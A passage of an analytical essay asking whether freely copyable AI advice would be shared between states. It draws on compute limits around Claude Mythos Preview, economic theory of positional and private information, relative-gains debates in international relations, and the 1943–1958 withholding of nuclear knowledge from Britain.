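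They conclude that governments should pay for machines to run open models as well as for the training. To the objection that commercial firms already host open models cheaply, they reply that these firms can change their terms or withdraw at any time. That is a fair worry about a service on which a state depends, though it is weaker where several firms host the same weights, since a user can move from one to another. If a sharing pledge covers only the weights, whether a state can use them depends on who pays to run the model.

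### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

Crowding became a political issue in April and May 2026. In early April, the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but decided against a general release because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic let about 50 organisations test the model on their own systems. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies with access, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access*.

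Anthropic then proposed adding about 70 organisations, and the White House objected. According to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*, officials worried that someone would misuse the model, especially after a small group of unauthorised users got into it on the day of the announcement. They also reportedly feared that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve 120 organisations without worsening service for government users, including the National Security Agency. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits* adds that David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, was among the officials who believed Anthropic had less compute than its competitors. Anthropic had signed deals for more, but the new capacity would take time to arrive.

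"Compute is not a constraint", an Anthropic spokesperson replied in a statement to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*.

Whether the company or the officials were right depends on how busy the machines already were. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, the average time from asking to receiving an answer is s/(1 − u), where s is the time the work itself takes and u is the share of the time that the machine is busy. Suppose, using invented percentages, that the first 50 organisations kept Anthropic's machines busy 10 per cent of the time. With 120 equally heavy users, that would rise to 24 per cent, and the average time would go from 1.1 to 1.3 times s, which few people would notice. But if the first 50 had kept the machines busy 40 per cent of the time, 120 would raise that to 96 per cent, and the average time would go from 1.7 to 25 times s. So a company with spare capacity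 could truthfully say there was no constraint, and officials who thought it had little spare capacity could reasonably be alarmed.

Both sides had motives for their claims. Companies don't like to tell customers that they are short of compute, and officials who already thought the model dangerous may have welcomed a second objection. Epoch AI noted in May that Anthropic had cut users' quotas at peak hours, which suggests that it was short of compute for its ordinary products, but it could still have set aside enough for Mythos.

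The dispute shows that a powerful user saw other people's access as a threat to its own. That fear makes good sense for a service in which each organisation asks about its own systems and so needs fresh answers, but not for a file or a published answer. The dispute doesn't show that a shortage kept the 70 organisations out, because the security objection would have stood even if Anthropic had had unlimited machines.

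### What heavy use costs

The best public figures on heavy AI use come from an AI company's own staff. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how the company's researchers use AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. The heaviest users reached $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

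List prices overstate what the machines cost to run. Epoch AI guesses that about half of what OpenAI charges is gross margin. If so, the median researcher costs OpenAI closer to $1,200 a day.

A pledge to give 100 scientists in each of 190 states as much AI as a median OpenAI researcher uses, for 250 working days a year, would cost $11.4 billion a year at list prices. That is more than donors had paid into COVAX by the end of 2021, and the holder would have to pay that amount every year.

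The company's own researchers would also want those machines. OpenAI asked 101 people what share of their team's headcount they would hypothetically give up for three months of access to the best agents, and the median answer was 40 per cent. A manager who values access that highly would notice losing capacity to a foreign ministry.

### Whether the scarcity will last

An optimist can accept all of this and still argue that the shortage is temporary. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, while the computing power of the chips grew only 2.6-fold. Newer chips are better suited to the work than their raw speed suggests. Prices are falling even faster. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) collected past and present prices for running standard AI tests and found that the price of a given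 level of performance falls five- to tenfold each year.

If that continued for two years, the $10,000 question would cost between $100 and $400, and answering all 190 different questions would cost at most $76,000. Fresh answers would then be like web searches, which also use machine time, though nobody worries about taking a search away from someone else. Machine time could be plentiful by then. Li and Bye (2026) calculate in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* that the chips made over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's best models, or billions on cheaper ones.

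The case against starts from the claim that people use more AI as its price falls. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in a passage quoted by Willison (2025) that the cost of a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year and that "lower prices lead to much more use". In line with this, Epoch AI expected in May that capacity for a model of fixed size would grow about 3.4-fold a year, while its rough measures of demand were growing about tenfold. If both trends held, demand would nearly triple relative to capacity each year. It would still more than double if capacity grew 4.6-fold, the newer figure. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported even faster growth within OpenAI in October, where researchers' spending on coding agents had recently been doubling about every month.

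People also move on to harder questions. Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the progress on advanced tests had required more expensive models. When last year's model becomes cheaper to use, a laboratory may spend the same budget on a problem that model could not solve.

These demand figures are weak evidence of a lasting shortage. They count tokens from large and small models together, and Epoch AI itself calls them imperfect. Some of the growth happened only because AI became cheaper, and that growth would slow if prices rose.

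The price of answering a question of fixed difficulty seems likely to keep falling, so within a few years a holder of advanced AI could probably give every state answers of 2026 quality for very little money. But answers from the newest models may stay scarce for as long as people keep finding valuable uses for them. Epoch AI expects a similar division, with everyday users on small, cheap models and the largest models kept for the most productive work.

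Older models may be good enough for a ministry planning its malaria programme, but perhaps not for one defending its computers against attackers with newer models. GLM 5.3 built its Firefox attacks by studying security patches that had not yet reached users, so a defender may have only days to act and can't wait two years for cheaper answers.

### Checking an answer

The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46 per cent of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The rest failed or needed someone to step in. An adviser with that record can be very useful, but the user has to find out which answers to trust.

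Checking was a problem even in mathematics. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published a large set of results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts, because a sign error had undermined an argument and work that relied on it, and revised 14 others. Anyone who had saved the first version had also copied the mistake. They could copy the corrections just as easily, if they knew to look for them.

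OpenAI also released formal versions of many of the proofs, written so that a computer can verify each step. Any reader can repeat that check almost for free. Testing a proposed malaria vaccine, by contrast, takes laboratories, volunteers and years of work by trained staff, who are not available for other trials while they run this one.

The result of a check can also be copied, so 190 states could share a single trial or expert review. They will do so only if they trust whoever carried it out. If a review takes an expert 50 hours and every state insists on its own, the same freely copied advice takes 9,500 hours to review instead of 50. A state that suspects the holder of slanting its advice has good reason to insist on its own review, particularly if the two are rivals.

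### Adapting an answer

Tan and colleagues cite GPT-SW3 as an example of adaptation. Its developers first trained the Swedish model because ChatGPT performed poorly in Swedish and other Nordic languages. Anyone could then use it, but few people outside the region would want to. When only one country needs an adapted version, that country has to pay the full cost of making it, however cheap the copies are.

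A lot of adaptation also requires people who know which clinics have working refrigerators and which advice the nurses will ignore. Like the engineers who taught vaccine production, they can work in only one place at a time.

AI can do some of this, such as translating guidance or reworking a vaccination schedule for a smaller budget, and a cheap model may be good enough. But the model has to generate a new answer each time, so there is still a compute bill, though a smaller one.

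### Where premise 2 holds

Premise 2 is true of model weights and stored answers. It is true of checking advice only where a computer can repeat the check or where states accept one another's results. For new answers, it is nearly true when computers have spare capacity but false when they are busy. It is mostly false of adapting advice, at least where that depends on local staff.

The optimist's case therefore depends heavily on what a holder promises. If it promises to publish everything its AI advisor has worked out about malaria, it could never blame a shortage of machines for failing to do so. A promise to answer whatever 190 governments send in is more like COVAX's, because the holder has to reserve capacity that its own staff and paying customers want, and decide who waits when the machines are full.

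## When an answer is worth less because others have it

According to premise 3, the holder of an AI advisor would have no strong reason to refuse foreign governments' questions if the shortage of machines ended and it could answer them all without delaying its own work. But the advantage motive would remain wherever an answer loses value for the holder once others have it.

### Positional goods

The economist Fred Hirsch described this kind of loss in his book *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). Its chapter *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity* discusses goods that people value, directly or indirectly, because they are scarce. Hirsch called them positional goods and argued that economic growth could never satisfy the demand for them. For example, a richer country can give every child a better education, but it cannot put every child at the top of the class. *Why do we still worship at the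 altar of economic growth?*, a CUSP essay by Hirsch's son, explains that the overall value of such goods is finite.

A good's positional value is the part of its value to its holder that depends on others not having it. Many answers have both positional and ordinary value. A farmer who learns early that a drought is coming can store water, which helps just as much if the neighbours do the same. The farmer can also buy grain before the price rises, which works only if few other people know. Free copying ends scarcity caused by the cost of supplying another user, but each new copy reduces the answer's positional value.

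### What a forecast is worth to one person and to everyone

Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information and the Reward to Inventive Activity*, showed how far the private and social value of information can diverge. He separated foreknowledge from discovery. Foreknowledge is early news of something that everyone will learn in time, such as next year's weather. Discovery is finding out something that nature would never reveal on its own, such as the properties of a new alloy.

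In his main example, the only good is corn, and next year's weather will be either good or bad. Everyone has 100 units of corn now and will have 200 next year if the weather is good or 80 if it is bad. They all think good weather has a 60 per cent chance. They can also trade today's corn for claims on next year's. A claim to one unit if the weather is good costs 0.3 units of today's corn, and a claim to one unit if it is bad costs 0.5.

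Suppose one woman secretly learns that the weather will be good. Her claims to 80 units in bad weather are now worthless, but nobody else knows that, so she sells them for 40 units of today's corn. She uses that corn to buy claims to another 133 units in good weather, so next year she has 333 units instead of 200.

If everybody hears the forecast at the same time, bad-weather claims immediately become worthless and the woman can't sell hers. Each person ends up with the 200 units they would have had anyway. When she alone had the forecast, her extra corn came entirely from the people she traded with. Hirshleifer concluded that this community should pay nothing for a public forecast, although each member would pay a lot for a private one.

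A public forecast becomes useful once people can change what they produce. In Hirshleifer's next example, each person can invest one unit of today's corn to get 2.5 extra units next year, but must choose whether the extra comes in good weather or bad. Without a forecast, they all prepare for bad weather, because bad-weather corn sells for more. A public forecast of good weather lets them all switch, and each has 202.5 units next year instead of 200. If only one person knew the forecast, she would have 337.5 units, so secrecy is worth 135 units to her.

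That incentive can reverse after she has traded. If she has spent all her wealth on good-weather claims at 0.3, she wants the news to spread, because it will raise their price to 0.5. Hirshleifer pointed out that an informed trader in this position has every reason to publicise what she knows. An AI company could do the same by buying shares on its advisor's recommendation and then publishing the recommendation for free. This would look generous and might help other firms plan, but it would come too late for anyone else to make the trading profit.

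Hirshleifer extended the argument to inventions. Eli Whitney patented the cotton gin in 1794 and spent years trying, mostly without success, to make people pay for using it. As the first person to know that cotton was about to become much cheaper to process, he could also have speculated in cotton, land or shipping. Hirshleifer acknowledged that an inventor may have little money to bet with and that many other events affect prices. He found no necessary relation between how useful an invention is and how much someone can profit from knowing about it early. A cure for a rare disease may have great social value but hardly any positional value, while the reverse may be true of learning a day early that a currency will fall.

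### Why a trading insight wears out

In *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), Grossman and Stiglitz studied what happens as more traders learn the same thing. In their model, people can hold a safe asset or a risky one, and anyone can pay to learn something about the risky asset's return. Informed traders buy when the asset looks cheap, which raises its price. Uninformed traders can then infer some of the information from the price.

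As more traders become informed, each one's advantage shrinks because everyone else can learn more from the price and there are fewer uninformed people to profit from. Suppose an AI advisor correctly works out that a $10 share is worth $12, and each buyer who acts on this raises the price by 10 cents. The first buyer makes about $2 a share and the eleventh about $1. The twenty-first pays $12 and gains nothing from the advice, even though it is still correct.

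Grossman and Stiglitz also concluded that if prices revealed everything informed traders knew, nobody would pay for information. But if nobody paid for it, prices would reveal nothing, and it would be worth paying for again. They describe a "fundamental conflict" between spreading information efficiently and giving people a reason to acquire it. A company that had promised to publish all its advisor's trading advice immediately would have little reason to ask for any. The 190 states that received the advice would also gain little from it, because they would all be trying to buy the same thing.

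### A decision rule

The holder's choice comes down to four quantities. Let b be what the holder gains by sharing an answer, such as payment, goodwill or a favour in return. Let c be the cost of supplying the recipient, r the advantage the holder loses and d the harm it expects the recipient to do. All four are in the same units and are the holder's own estimates. The holder shares if

b > c + r + d.

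Free copying sets c to zero, which leaves b > r + d. It therefore changes the decision only when

r + d < b ≤ c + r + d.

The table applies the rule to three cases in which supplying the recipient used to cost 20. All the numbers are invented.

| Answer | b | r | d | Needed to share when c = 20 | Needed to share when c = 0 | Effect of free copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug design | 5 | 1 | 0 | more than 21 | more than 1 | withheld before, shared after |
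| Unknown software flaw | 5 | 60 | 10 | more than 90 | more than 70 | withheld before and after |
| Storm forecast | 30 | 1 | 0 | more than 21 | more than 1 | shared before and after |

In the first case, a state considers sending a drug design to a poor country that makes medicines only for its own people. The state expects some goodwill and would lose almost nothing, but it used to have to send engineers as well. If an AI advisor can replace the engineers with written instructions that can be copied for free, the state shares the design. The optimist expects this to happen in general.

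In the second case, a security agency knows of a software flaw that the software's maker has not found. The agency can use the flaw to read a rival's messages until somebody repairs it. A description of the flaw would be easy to send, but the agency would lose a valuable source by telling others, and some of them might use the flaw themselves.

The holder of the storm forecast would share it even at the old cost of copying, perhaps because the neighbours send back measurements that improve the next forecast. Free copying lowers that cost but doesn't change the holder's decision, so this case is not evidence for premise 3.

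Free copying changes more decisions when more answers are like the drug design. If b − r − d were spread evenly between −50 and 50 across all the answers a holder had, saving 20 on each would change one decision in five. The share would be higher for a pledge that covered only medicine and close to zero for one that covered only espionage. Free copying also changes few decisions where c was already small.

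Free copying also affects r and d, because a recipient can pass a copy on. Suppose the security agency is considering telling one trusted ally about the flaw, with r at 2, d at 1 and b at 5. It should tell the ally, because b exceeds the combined loss of 3. But if there is a one in ten chance that the ally's copy leaks to everyone, causing the full losses of 60 and 10, the expected loss rises to 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 70 = 9.7. That exceeds b, so the agency should keep quiet.

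### Which questions have a high r

A medical answer usually loses little value to a government when other countries have it too, because patients who recover in Peru take nothing away from patients in Norway. A seller of medicine is an exception, since it may lose customers to whoever learns the method, as what happened to vaccine know-how in the pandemic suggests.

Much of basic science is similar. A physicist who has proved a theorem usually wants others to read it, because the credit goes to whoever publishes first. Scientists give up the most advantage by sharing a result just before publication and much less afterwards, unless the result leads quickly to a product or a weapon.

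Trade negotiation is different because the two sides are dividing something. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), an essay by a political scientist, compares international bargaining to two states dividing a dollar, where a better deal for one is a worse deal for the other. Suppose a country would pay up to $100 million for a supply of gas, and the seller would accept as little as $60 million. If the buyer's AI advisor works out the seller's minimum, the buyer may get the gas for $61 million. If the seller gets equally good advice about the buyer, they might settle at $80 million instead, in which case sharing the advisor cost the buyer $19 million. General advice on drafting a trade treaty has a much lower r, since both sides benefit from a treaty without mistakes.

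In military planning, r can be nearly the whole value of the answer. A plan for a surprise attack is useless once the other side has read it. But it matters a great deal who receives the answer. A plan for defending a shared border may be worth more when an ally has a copy, though much of the same advice would be disastrous if an enemy had it.

### Answers about how to build a better AI advisor

An answer about how to build a better AI advisor may have the highest r, because it can improve every later answer, including later answers to the same question. A state that shares a better way to train an AI advisor gives away more than it would by sharing a single drug design, because the recipient gets some help with every later drug, trade negotiation and military plan.

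The size of r then depends on whether a lead grows. Suppose a leading company's advisor is 10 per cent better than its rival's. If both advisors improve by the same percentage every year, the lead stays at 10 per cent. But if better advisors are also better at finding improvements, the lead grows. In an invented example, the rival's advisor starts with a quality of 1 and the leader's with 1.1, and each advisor's annual growth rate is 20 per cent multiplied by its current quality. The rival's advisor therefore improves by 20 per cent in the first year and the leader's by 22 per cent, and after five years the leader's is about 35 per cent better. If improvements instead become harder to find as advisors get better, the lead shrinks, and the leader gives up less by sharing an improvement that the rival would soon have found anyway.

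The whole argument therefore depends on how such improvements accumulate. An optimist who expects leads to shrink can treat AI research much like other science, while a critic who expects them to grow will think that even a small hint to a rival is a serious loss, which no likely amount of goodwill would make up for.

The problem partly extends to research meant to make AI safer. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* notes that some safety techniques also make models perform better. Its example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgments of its replies. A state might want every developer to have a technique that prevents accidents, but hesitate to share it if it also produced a better product. The paper finds less of this risk in shared protocols and in research on verification, which covers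 ways to check what other developers are doing.

### Answers that gain value when others have them

Some answers are worth more to each holder when others have them too. If a country finds a better way to control malaria and its neighbour adopts it, fewer infected people and mosquitoes cross the border, so the first country's programme works better than it could alone. Technical standards can be like this too, since a common format for medical records is of little use to a country if no other country uses it.

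In the decision rule, r is negative for such an answer. Suppose the country with the malaria method expects 5 in goodwill and the equivalent of 15 in fewer infections at home, so that b = 5, r = −15 and d = 0. It should share as long as supplying the neighbour costs less than 20. Counting the fewer infections under b instead would give the same result. Benefits that large often justify sharing even when copying isn't free, though free copying lets the holder reach more neighbours, including those whose infections rarely spread abroad.

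Rivals sometimes share for this reason. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* recounts that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for Permissive Action Links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. An accidental Soviet launch would have been a catastrophe for Americans too. The early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons, so the United States could share only the part with a negative r.

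The two parts are often hard to separate in this way. A detailed answer about how a virus spreads could help a neighbour contain an outbreak and help someone else start one, in which case a high d may outweigh a negative r.

Most of the benefit may also go to people other than the holder. Everyone in a region gains when malaria declines, but a company that owns the method loses sales by sharing it, while governments and patients receive most of the gain. The company's b is then small even though the world's is large. A government could close the gap by paying the company at least r to publish the method.

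### Whether states care about relative gains

Between states, r depends on how much each state minds others gaining more than it does. Political scientists argued about this in the late 1980s and early 1990s, mostly with trade and military alliances in mind. Realists, who stress that no world government protects states from one another, expected states to care about relative gains, or how much they gain compared with others. Liberal institutionalists thought states cared mainly about absolute gains, or how much they gain themselves, and that international institutions could help them cooperate.

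The best-known realist statement is Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*. He described states as "defensive positionalists", which above all want to prevent others from becoming relatively stronger. A state might therefore turn down a profitable agreement because its partner would profit more. Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, restates the formula that Grieco used for this:

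U = V − k(W − V).

Here U is what the agreement is worth to the state, V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k is how sensitive the state is to the gap between those gains. Grieco expected k to be above zero even between allies.

In Lieshout's example, one state would gain 25 and its partner 60, a gap of 35. If k is 0.7, the agreement is worth 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5 to the first state, so it accepts. If k is 1, the agreement is worth 25 − 35 = −10, so it refuses. The term k(W − V) corresponds to r in the decision rule. Because k can be higher for a hostile state than for a friendly one, a state may share an answer with one and not the other, and supplying the answer for free doesn't change k.

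Lieshout showed that Grieco's formula permits some agreements that Grieco's verbal description rules out, including this one when k is 0.7. He also thought Grieco had neglected what happens if the two states fail to agree. A state facing destruction by a common enemy will join an alliance even if its ally gains far more from it. Similarly, two rivals that were both losing thousands of people a day to a pandemic might share an AI answer about how to stop it, even if one of them gained far more.

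Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, used a simple game-theoretic model to link changes in states' concern for relative gains to changes in the constraints they face, rather than in what they want. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, which builds on his work, compares states to firms. Economists assume that a firm wants profit whether it has many competitors or none, and they attribute differences in its behaviour to differences in the market. Similarly, a state that fears attack has more reason to worry about what its partner will do with its gains than a state that feels secure. On this view, r would fall if relations between two rivals improved, even if neither became more generous.

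### Two states or many

Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepted that concern about relative gains can prevent two states from cooperating, but argued that it weakens as the number of states grows. An example with invented numbers shows one reason. Suppose a state shares an answer that is worth 10 to the recipient and gets 4 in return, and it cares only about how its own gain compares with the average gain of all other states. With two states, it falls behind by 6, so it refuses. With three, the others gain 5 on average and it falls behind by 1. With four, their average is about 3.3 and it comes out ahead by about 0.7. With 190, the recipient's gain hardly affects the average, so the state comes out ahead by almost the full 4.

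Publishing an answer online differs from the two-state deal in the example. If every other state gains 10 and the publisher gets only 4 in return altogether, it falls 6 behind their average, however many states there are. It comes out ahead if several recipients each give back something worth 4, which is easier to arrange through a club than through a public website. Snidal's result therefore supports the optimist's case more for exchanges of answers than for gifts to the whole world.

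Realists disputed the result. Grieco objected in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal 1993) that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument instead of confronting it. Snidal responded with another proof that did not depend on the disputed assumptions. Mosher (2003) argued in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases* that states compare percentage gains, and that new states now mostly appear when an old one breaks up. The same gain is a larger percentage for a small state than for a large one, so a large state may worry about a deal that looks fair in absolute terms. Under his assumptions, Mosher found that concern about relative gains can still inhibit cooperation under many conditions as the number of states grows.

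Snidal allowed that relative gains may matter when a few states are much more important than the rest. That exception could cover much of AI. The United States and China have most of the world's AI compute, so each may judge advanced AI answers mainly by how much they would help the other. Neither has the same reason to worry about sharing a malaria answer with Peru, unless it expects Peru to pass along something the other could use.

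In a survey experiment during the US-China trade war, Yeung and Quek (*Relative Gains in the Shadow of a Trade War*) found that when both sides gain from trade, people want their own side to gain more. Nguyen, Sattler and Schweinberger (2022) used parallel surveys in both countries to study how the changing balance of power affects support for economic cooperation. They link the tension over trade to citizens' growing concern about unequal gains, and their argument implies that people in the declining power will be more critical of cooperation than people in the rising one.

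These results make it harder to dismiss the concern as purely theoretical. But they are about trade and public opinion, and voters may never hear about most of the technical answers a government could share. A government may also care more than its voters do about military secrets and less about headline trade figures.

### What the rule leaves out

The decision rule treats the holder as a single person weighing four numbers, but governments and companies are made up of people with competing interests. A health ministry may want to publish a drug design that the trade ministry wants to keep for domestic manufacturers. The result may depend on which ministry the head of government needs more before an election. The people who lose from sharing are often few and well organised, like the shareholders of one company, while those who would benefit live abroad and can't vote.

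Law can override the calculation, either by restricting sharing or by requiring it. A researcher willing to send encryption software to a foreign colleague may have to check it against the US government's Commerce Control List, which restricts certain exports. A contract or a condition of public funding can oblige a company to share something it would rather keep. A fine could be counted as part of c or b, though many officials obey a rule without working out the penalty for breaking it.

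Some holders also share because they think they should. A scientist may publish a treatment out of a sense of duty, and a company's founders may keep an old promise after it has become expensive. We could fit these cases into the rule by adding the satisfaction of doing right to b. But if b can include anything that might have moved the holder, the rule can't predict decisions, because any decision would fit it after the fact. To test the rule, we have to estimate r and d before the holder decides.

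## Nuclear knowledge withheld from Britain, 1943 to 1958

Between 1943 and 1945 American presidents promised to share nuclear knowledge with Britain. By the summer of 1946 the United States had largely backed out, and its officials recorded many of their reasons in writing. Premise 3 should hold here if it holds anywhere, because Britain was a close ally, its scientists had helped to produce the knowledge, and a drawing of a reactor was as easy to copy as any other drawing.

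### The wartime promises

In July 1941 a committee of British scientists set out the steps needed to build a uranium bomb, and by September Britain had become the first state to decide to build one. Brown writes in *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation* that when President Roosevelt then proposed a joint project, the British thought they were ahead in the science and showed no enthusiasm. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, had warned that whoever owned a uranium enrichment plant could dictate terms to the rest of the world. He said that however much he trusted his neighbour, he was "very much averse to putting [himself] completely at his mercy".

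A year later Britain could not spare the steel or the skilled workers for even a pilot plant, while the American effort had grown into the Manhattan Project. Now the British wanted to join and the Americans were reluctant. Each country was less interested in sharing when it believed it was ahead, as we would expect from the advantage motive.

Churchill and Roosevelt reached a settlement at Quebec on 19 August 1943. Under the terms in Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943), neither country would ever use the bomb against the other, and each needed the other's consent to use it against anyone else or to pass on information about it. Members of a Combined Policy Committee and their immediate advisers would share all information. Scientists working on the same part of the research would have "full and effective interchange". The committee would approve whatever exchange about the design,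 construction and operation of large plants was needed to finish the project "at the earliest moment". Britain therefore had a claim on plant designs only while they helped to produce the wartime bomb. Another clause let the American president decide what commercial benefits Britain would get after the war.

In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill met at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York, and initialled a memorandum that went further. It said "full collaboration" for military and commercial purposes should continue after Japan's defeat "unless and until terminated by joint agreement". According to Brown, Roosevelt never told any member of his government about it. When he died in April 1945, the responsible American officials had no authenticated text, and Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, had to ask the British for one. Churchill sent him a photograph of it with a covering note,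 *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*.

Both promises were secret, so they were not sharing pledges, which are public. American voters did not know about the promises, so they could not object when their government broke one.

### The refusal that came before the law

In November 1945 President Truman met Clement Attlee, the new British prime minister, and Mackenzie King of Canada in Washington. On 16 November they signed a memorandum stating their desire for "full and effective cooperation in the field of atomic energy". Within months their governments disagreed about what this meant. Arneson, the State Department's special assistant for atomic energy, later summarised the dispute for the department in *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*.

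Britain had announced that it would build large reactors to make plutonium, and wanted American information to help. The American members of the Combined Policy Committee gave several reasons for holding back. They thought the United Nations (UN) Charter would oblige them to register any new agreement, and that the publicity might upset UN talks on international control of atomic energy. They also questioned whether to help build plutonium reactors in a country that would be so exposed in another war.

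Attlee argued that Britain had given up its own atomic projects during the war and was now entitled to help. He complained that the Americans cooperated on raw materials, where they benefited, but were far less willing to cooperate where Britain would benefit. Truman maintained that the November memorandum covered only basic science. He said that when he signed it, he did not understand it to require him to provide designs for a plutonium plant and help build and run it.

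Some of what Britain wanted could not simply be copied. Help with building and running a plant would have taken up American engineers' time, just as teaching vaccine production took up the time of AstraZeneca's staff. But the designs were documents that could easily be copied, and none of the American objections Arneson records was about a lack of engineers.

In July 1946 the two governments agreed to split new uranium ore equally, although the American programme could not get all it needed and Britain was accumulating far more than it could use. That summer, the United States therefore gave up half of a scarce material it wanted for itself but withheld knowledge it could have shared and still kept, the reverse of what an optimist about sharing would expect.

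Britain probably received ore because it had a say in where the ore went, rather than because the United States was generous. The two countries had been buying it together through a joint body since 1944. Britain had no comparable control over American plant designs.

### Restricted Data

While the governments argued, Congress was writing the law that would control atomic energy in peacetime. Senator Brien McMahon introduced a bill in December 1945 with a clause that let basic scientific information circulate freely. The final version omitted the clause, according to a history from Y-12, a nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee. Quist explains in *Security Classification of Information* that lawmakers found it hard to separate basic science from the related technical information they wanted to control.

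The Atomic Energy Act, which became law on 1 August 1946, created a legal category called Restricted Data. Atomic Archive's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946) defines this as "all data concerning" making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material (the uranium or plutonium that releases the energy), and using that material to generate power. The only exception was data that the new Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian body, decided it could safely publish.

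Restricted Data is often called "born secret", or "born classified" in Quist's wording, because it is secret from the moment it exists until an official acts to release it. Other documents ordinarily become secret only when an official decides that they should. Restricted Data also does not have to belong to the government. If an engineer at a private firm thought of a better way to enrich uranium and wrote it down at home, the notes would be Restricted Data before anyone in the government knew about them.

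Congress made no exception for allies. Anyone who disclosed Restricted Data in order to help "any foreign nation" could go to prison for up to twenty years, and anyone who did so to injure the United States could face execution if the jury recommended it. The Act also banned all exchange of information with other countries on industrial uses until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. Only treaties approved by the Senate and agreements later approved by Congress could override the Act. The promises made at Quebec and Hyde Park could not, because Congress had never considered them.

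Under the law, British scientists still working in the United States lost access to papers they had written only days before, according to *Quebec Agreement*, an encyclopedia article. They still remembered what they had written, and British veterans of the Manhattan Project took a good deal of knowledge home. In January 1947 a small group of ministers secretly decided that Britain would build its own bomb. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, told them that Britain could not afford to "acquiesce in an American monopoly".

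### What Congress knew and what it feared

The bill the Senate passed would have permitted some sharing of information about industrial uses. The Evening Star's *Industrial Uses* (1946) reported that the House of Representatives removed that provision by 99 votes to 94. Three members could have saved it by voting the other way. Charles Elston, a Republican from Ohio, argued that the provision amounted to promising in advance to share industrial secrets with other nations.

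Members were also worried about spies. In February 1946, while they were considering the bill, the public learned of a Soviet spy network in Canada. One of the spies was Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had worked on the Manhattan Project in Montreal. Brown notes that the part of the bill titled "Dissemination of Information" was soon retitled "Control of Information". Quist adds that Congress already doubted whether the Espionage Act of 1917 was strong enough to protect atomic secrets.

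McMahon and his colleagues did not know what Roosevelt had promised. Churchill, prime minister again, showed McMahon the Quebec Agreement at the British Embassy in Washington in January 1952. He told Parliament on 5 April 1954 that McMahon had replied, "If we had seen this agreement there would have been no MacMahon Act" (Hansard, 1954).

Churchill was not a neutral witness, since he was defending his own record that day. McMahon had died by then. University of Toronto Libraries' *December 1953-January 1954* describes a history of wartime cooperation that Churchill had planned in the hope of persuading Congress to relax the law. McMahon had been more cautious in his public statement in 1952, saying that nobody had told his committee the nature of the agreements while it was drafting the law, and that Congress might now reconsider.

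Attlee told the same debate that Truman's administration had been "fully prepared" to honour its agreements until the Senate prevented it. But according to Arneson, American officials had refused to share the plant information, and the committee's talks had broken down, before the Act became law. If Congress had known of the promises, it might have written a milder law, but Britain would probably still not have received the designs.

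Congress's reaction to the Quebec Agreement also counts against Churchill's story. Members learned of the agreement in 1947 (International Churchill Society, 2013). Brown singles out two awkward discoveries: that the United States needed British consent to use its own bomb, and that Britain was getting half the uranium from the Belgian Congo. The administration consulted the congressional committee on atomic energy and reopened talks with Britain. Arneson lists five American aims for those talks, of which four concerned uranium and none was to restore the exchange of information.

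The result was an understanding of 7 January 1948, known as the modus vivendi. It replaced the Quebec Agreement and ended Britain's right to be asked before the United States used the bomb. The United States began to receive most of the available ore, and in return the two countries exchanged information in nine agreed areas. Britain therefore had to give up uranium, among other things, for information that could be copied for free. The Americans interpreted the nine areas more narrowly than Britain would have liked.

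### Advantage, leaks and domestic politics

The clearest evidence that the United States withheld knowledge to keep an advantage concerns industry. Elston wanted to protect industrial secrets, and the Quebec Agreement had already put the commercial benefits under the American president's control. Attlee's complaint about raw materials also fits Grieco's claim that states mind an ally's gains. But commercial rivalry doesn't explain why officials worried about plutonium reactors in a country the Soviet Union might attack.

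Fear that British secrets would reach Moscow, through a spy or an invading army, explains more of the military refusal. This fear combines the advantage and safety motives, because Americans worried that a leak would help the Soviet Union catch up and become more dangerous. Concern about spies can also explain part of the ban on civilian exchange, since power reactors also make plutonium. The timing fits less well, because Truman, Attlee and King already knew about the spy network in Canada when they promised full cooperation in November 1945. The spies seem to have had more effect on policy once the public knew about them.

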